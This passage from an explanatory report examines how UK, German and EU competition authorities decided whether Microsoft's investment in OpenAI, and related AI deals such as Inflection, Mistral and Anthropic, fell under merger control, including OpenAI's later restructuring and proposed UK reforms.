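In its overall assessment, the CMA relied on evidence that OpenAI had found new investors, pursued deals with third parties, and acted against Microsoft's interests over computing supply. The assessment did not cite the nonprofit, and the profit cap appears only in the background section. An ordinary start-up that gave its largest investor no directors and few votes could have produced the same evidence.

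OpenAI's structure may have indirectly helped the deal escape merger review. An investor that puts $13 billion into a conventional company would normally expect votes and a board seat, and those would have brought Microsoft closer to de facto control. But the structure did not rule out a board seat, and OpenAI had offered Microsoft one in their first two agreements.

The structure may even have given Microsoft more influence. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money on more conventional terms. This was part of the reason it needed Microsoft's cooperation. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain influence. The CMA redacted the name of the right, but it was probably the approval right that Michael Wetter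 of Microsoft later described in court. The CMA agreed that the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

### How the case closed

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 by inviting comments, which it accepted until 3 January 2024. According to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal merger inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, so almost all of the 15 months of work took place beforehand. The full decision followed on 15 April.

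Because the CMA found no change of control, it did not decide whether the partnership met the turnover or share-of-supply test, whether a referral would have been in time, or whether the partnership harmed competition. It did have several concerns about competition. Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models, which could weaken its rivals in cloud computing and office software. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for suppliers of AI computing power, and the two companies competed in models and chatbots.

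The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) was therefore misleading. On the day of the decision, Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, wrote that nobody should read it as "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

### Was the decision political?

Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, said the decision showed the CMA had been "defanged". In January 2025 the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for ideas on economic growth. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, replaced him as interim chair. In February the government told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". Rosa Curling of Foxglove told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year, then dropped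 it within weeks of Gurr's arrival.

Bamford attributed the delay to the changing relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, and acknowledged that the CMA's pace mattered to business confidence. The timing is consistent with both his explanation and Foxglove's, since the new chair and the new computing terms both date from January 2025. In 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, the CMA had also decided that it lacked jurisdiction over other AI partnerships.

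Political pressure cannot explain why the CMA was out of time to review Microsoft's material influence, because that problem arose long before 2025. Such pressure could have affected the judgment on de facto control, where the law leaves more room for discretion, but the only public evidence that it did is the timing. Macfarlanes thought that the facts supported the decision and that the CMA might also have been relieved to avoid a contentious review.

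### Proposals to change the tests

The tests for jurisdiction may soon change. The CMA revised its guidance on them in October 2025, as Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* notes, and the government then proposed changing the legislation. It consulted from 20 January to 31 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Business and Trade closes consultation on refining competition regime* (2026).

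The proposals would replace open-ended criteria with fixed lists. The law firm Willkie reports that the CMA could measure share of supply only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. For material influence, it could consider five factors:

- shareholdings or voting rights
- rights to sit on the board or appoint directors
- vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
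- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

In its response to the consultation, the CMA welcomed these as "specific refinements" and said that more sweeping changes were unnecessary.

The government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) said the bill would clarify the tests for merger jurisdiction. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, published two days later, said the proposals would also limit the factors for de facto control but seemed unlikely to make much practical difference.

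The proposed changes would probably not have put Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI beyond the CMA's jurisdiction. Microsoft's computing contracts and licence would count as commercial arrangements, and none of the five factors depends on whether a charity controls the target. Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime*, a repost of the Macfarlanes article, similarly concludes more generally that the CMA would still have had grounds to carry out its AI inquiries. The government was still analysing responses to its consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, at the end of October 2026. The Starmer government, which had proposed the changes, had left office by then.

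## Germany, the European Union and deals without a nonprofit

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided on Microsoft and OpenAI about 18 months before the CMA did. It also found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but had gained it too early for the authority to review. The European Commission needed evidence of lasting control and did not find it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent may have mattered more under the Commission's test, but AI companies without a nonprofit parent have also made deals that fell outside merger control.

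### Germany

If a deal meets the German tests, the companies must notify it and wait for clearance. Going ahead early can bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the group's turnover, according to The Legal 500, a guide to law firms.

Germany reviews a deal only if it is a "concentration" and is large enough. Gaining control of a company counts as a concentration, and so does gaining "material competitive influence" over it, which takes much less. Until 2017, size was measured by turnover, and at least two of the companies needed turnover in Germany, so a buyer could pay billions for a start-up with no German turnover without notifying the deal. An amendment in June 2017 extended review to deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little German turnover, as long as it has substantial operations in Germany (CMS Law-Now, 2017).

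Microsoft's investment was a concentration, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, because it gave Microsoft material competitive influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. The first $1 billion was well above the €400 million threshold, but OpenAI's activities in Germany did not become substantial until 2023, after Microsoft had gained this influence.

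The $10 billion investment of January 2023 could still have needed a filing, because German law sometimes treats the strengthening of an existing link as a new concentration. The Bundeskartellamt looked at how the contracts and economic terms had developed and decided it could not assume that the link had strengthened. This is surprising, because the investment was several times larger than the earlier ones combined, and the announcement does not explain it. The decision is consistent with the CMA's later report that the 2023 agreements dropped Microsoft's right to appoint a director.

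The announcement does not mention OpenAI's charitable status. If Microsoft had first invested at the end of 2023, on the same terms and with the charity still in charge, it would probably have had to notify the deal. It would have been paying far more than €400 million for material influence over a company with substantial German operations.

The German decision also came too early to take account of Altman's dismissal. The Bundeskartellamt made it on 23 September, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), which was published two days before OpenAI's board dismissed him. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew. Until then, the authority would treat Microsoft and OpenAI as independent companies whose cooperation had to comply with ordinary competition law.

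### The European Union

The Commission's test is harder to meet. The EU Merger Regulation covers an investment only if the investor gains lasting control of the company, while material influence is enough in Germany and the UK.

On 9 January 2024, the European Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might be reviewable. The statement was one sentence in a press release mostly about other matters, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024). In April, Stolton's *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (2024) cited unnamed people who said that the Commission would not open a formal investigation.

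Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, confirmed this in a speech on 28 June, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted in full. She said two events had prompted the review: the January 2023 investment, and Altman's dismissal and return, after which Microsoft gained its observer's seat. The key question was whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control, and the Commission had concluded that it had not.

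A Microsoft spokesman welcomed the conclusion that the partnership "does not give Microsoft control over the company", the Dayton Daily News reported. This was consistent with Microsoft's admission to the CMA a month earlier that it had material influence over OpenAI, because the EU test requires more than that.

Vestager said that the Commission was "closing this chapter". Three Commission officials were more tentative in a policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024). They wrote that the Commission was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny and had "preliminarily concluded" that Microsoft lacked lasting control. The brief carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, so the speech is the better guide.

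The Commission continued to examine the partnership under the EU's antitrust rules, which cover agreements between companies and abuse of a dominant position. It can apply these rules without proving a change of control. In the same speech, Vestager announced a follow-up request for information about whether certain exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors.

### Did the nonprofit matter more under the EU test?

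OpenAI's nonprofit structure probably did let the deal escape EU merger review, though the European Commission has not said so. The EU test depends heavily on who runs the company. The nonprofit had formal control of OpenAI's management, and anyone arguing that Microsoft was in control would have had to show why that formal control was not decisive. In Germany, the nonprofit's control was no obstacle to review, because the test required only that Microsoft have influence, which it could have while someone else ran the company.

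The profit-sharing arrangement may have had a similar effect. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's structure led Microsoft to take a share of financial returns in January 2023 instead of a conventional stake, which might have carried enough votes for control.

However, many owners other than a charity can keep an investor from gaining control, including founders who hold most of their company's votes. Neither the January announcement nor Vestager's speech mentions the nonprofit or the profit cap, and the Commission's public statements do not explain in any detail why it found no control.

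### Four deals without a nonprofit parent

The CMA examined four other deals between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024. None of the developers had a nonprofit parent.

| Deal | What the larger company got | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | €15 million of convertible bonds; supply and distribution agreements | May: no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Almost all the staff; a licence to the technology | September: jurisdiction, cleared |
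| Amazon and Anthropic | $4 billion of notes convertible into non-voting shares; supply and distribution agreements | September: no jurisdiction |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | Non-voting shares and convertible notes; supply and distribution agreements | November: no jurisdiction |

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, was the easiest case. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) concluded that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral. Microsoft's bonds would have converted into less than 1 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft had no board seat or special vetoes. A few other shareholders, whose names are redacted, held an absolute majority of the votes. Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral could offer its models on other companies' platforms.

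Amazon's investment in Anthropic was much larger, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not decide whether it gave Amazon material influence, because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test for merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service in which the two companies together had a 25 per cent share of UK supply. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA said that Amazon's right to be consulted on significant business issues could, in principle, have contributed to material influence.

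Google, which Alphabet owns, had similar consultation rights, and in its case the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did decide whether it had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that it did not. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no right to a board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supply contracts to avoid depending on one company. It bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, and sold its models through both of their clouds as well as directly. Its internal documents gave no sign that it deferred to Google on commercial policy. Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low, and the CMA left open whether the companies' combined share of supply was large enough.

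These three deals show that a large technology company can invest in an AI developer without coming under UK merger control, even if no charity controls the developer. Microsoft's investment in Mistral is a weak comparison with its $13 billion investment in OpenAI because the Mistral stake was so small. Anthropic is closer in scale but has an unusual structure of its own. It is a public benefit corporation, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of its directors. The CMA did not give the trust as a reason for its decision in either Anthropic case, though it did record that, as far as Anthropic knew, no trustee had worked at Google.

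The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which had a nonprofit parent, but that Google had none over Anthropic, which had no such parent. These findings also count against the idea that OpenAI's structure limited investors' influence. Supply contracts explain much of the difference, because OpenAI had long depended on Microsoft for computing power, while Anthropic had at least two suppliers.

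Teodora Groza, writing for Stanford Law School, argues that competition authorities have no good tool for partnerships that are neither mergers nor cartels, and that merger control should not be the main tool for them. She thinks partnerships are much less of a concern if they are not exclusive and any start-up can get similar terms. The Commission's questions about exclusivity clauses are closer to that approach than its merger review was.

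### The Inflection deal

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, the start-up behind a chatbot called Pi, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which kept its products and stayed in business. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise" or only hired staff.

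Microsoft argued that it had acquired "bare assets", which any company can get by hiring people and buying equipment. It said the employees had resigned individually and the deal did not depend on how many of them accepted. It also said the licence was only meant to let them use what they knew without being sued.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). UK law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a buyer can acquire an enterprise without acquiring a company. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had got more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team arrived with shared know-how and established projects and could start work on Microsoft's products immediately. The staff and their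 know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI then helped to bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's jurisdiction. The CMA measured share of supply by UK visits to chatbot websites, and it counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because of that influence. Microsoft and Inflection's combined share was above 25 per cent, with Inflection adding between 0 and 5 percentage points. Without ChatGPT, the combined share might well have been below 25 per cent.

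Having established jurisdiction, the CMA assessed the deal's effect on competition, which it never did for the OpenAI partnership. It cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. Pi had very few UK users, and competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as much of a threat.

Germany and the EU also regarded the Inflection deal as a concentration, but neither reviewed its effect on competition. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) called it a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, but the authority could not review it because Pi had too few users in Germany. The OpenAI deal had failed the same condition a year earlier. In Brussels, Kowalski and colleagues wrote that Microsoft had taken on everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. Some member states asked the Commission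 to review the deal but withdrew their requests in September 2024, shortly after an EU court ruling clarified when such requests are allowed. The Commission then took no decision.

### OpenAI after October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated the plan for months and said they would not oppose it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. California's attorney general said his office would watch whether OpenAI kept to its charitable mission, which is a separate question from how Microsoft's stake affects competition.

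After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company, worth about $135 billion and slightly more than the Foundation's stake. Investors now hold ordinary shares without profit caps. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so Microsoft's shares do not let it choose any of them. Neither article describes what other voting rights the shares carry.

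Both companies made commercial concessions. Microsoft gained access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's board can no longer decide by itself that the company has reached general intelligence, and a panel of independent experts must now verify the claim. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing supply and has no rights to OpenAI's hardware products.

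Some critics doubt that the Foundation's control means much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told reporters that this control was "illusory", and Transformer noted that the two boards had almost the same members, who largely deferred to Altman. If they are right, that would show that Altman and his colleagues control OpenAI, but merger law would apply only if Microsoft controlled it or had at least gained influence over it.

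Neither article reports a merger filing or a new competition review of the stake in any country. This is weak evidence that there was none, because neither article is about merger control and US merger filings are confidential. In the UK, the CMA's case page on the partnership listed no new steps as of June 2026, though a new inquiry would probably have had its own page.

A filing looks most plausible in Germany, where buying 25 per cent of a company's shares can be enough to require one, according to The Legal 500. Microsoft had held no shares in OpenAI before, and by 2025 OpenAI's German operations were no longer too small for merger review. The companies could reply that Microsoft had been influential for years and that the new terms did not strengthen the link, particularly as Microsoft had lost its hold over OpenAI's computing supply. Review would have required Microsoft to move up to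 de facto control in the UK or lasting control in the EU, and a stake that elects no directors would be unlikely to give it either by itself.

The nonprofit could have made the most direct difference in the United States. Under HSR rules, shares count as voting shares only if they carry a vote for directors. If only the Foundation can choose OpenAI's directors, Microsoft's shares may not count, and Microsoft may not have had to file. Unlike in 2019 and 2023, the nonprofit's power over the board would then have directly affected the filing requirement. But a company can get the same result without a nonprofit by selling non-voting shares, as Anthropic did to Google.
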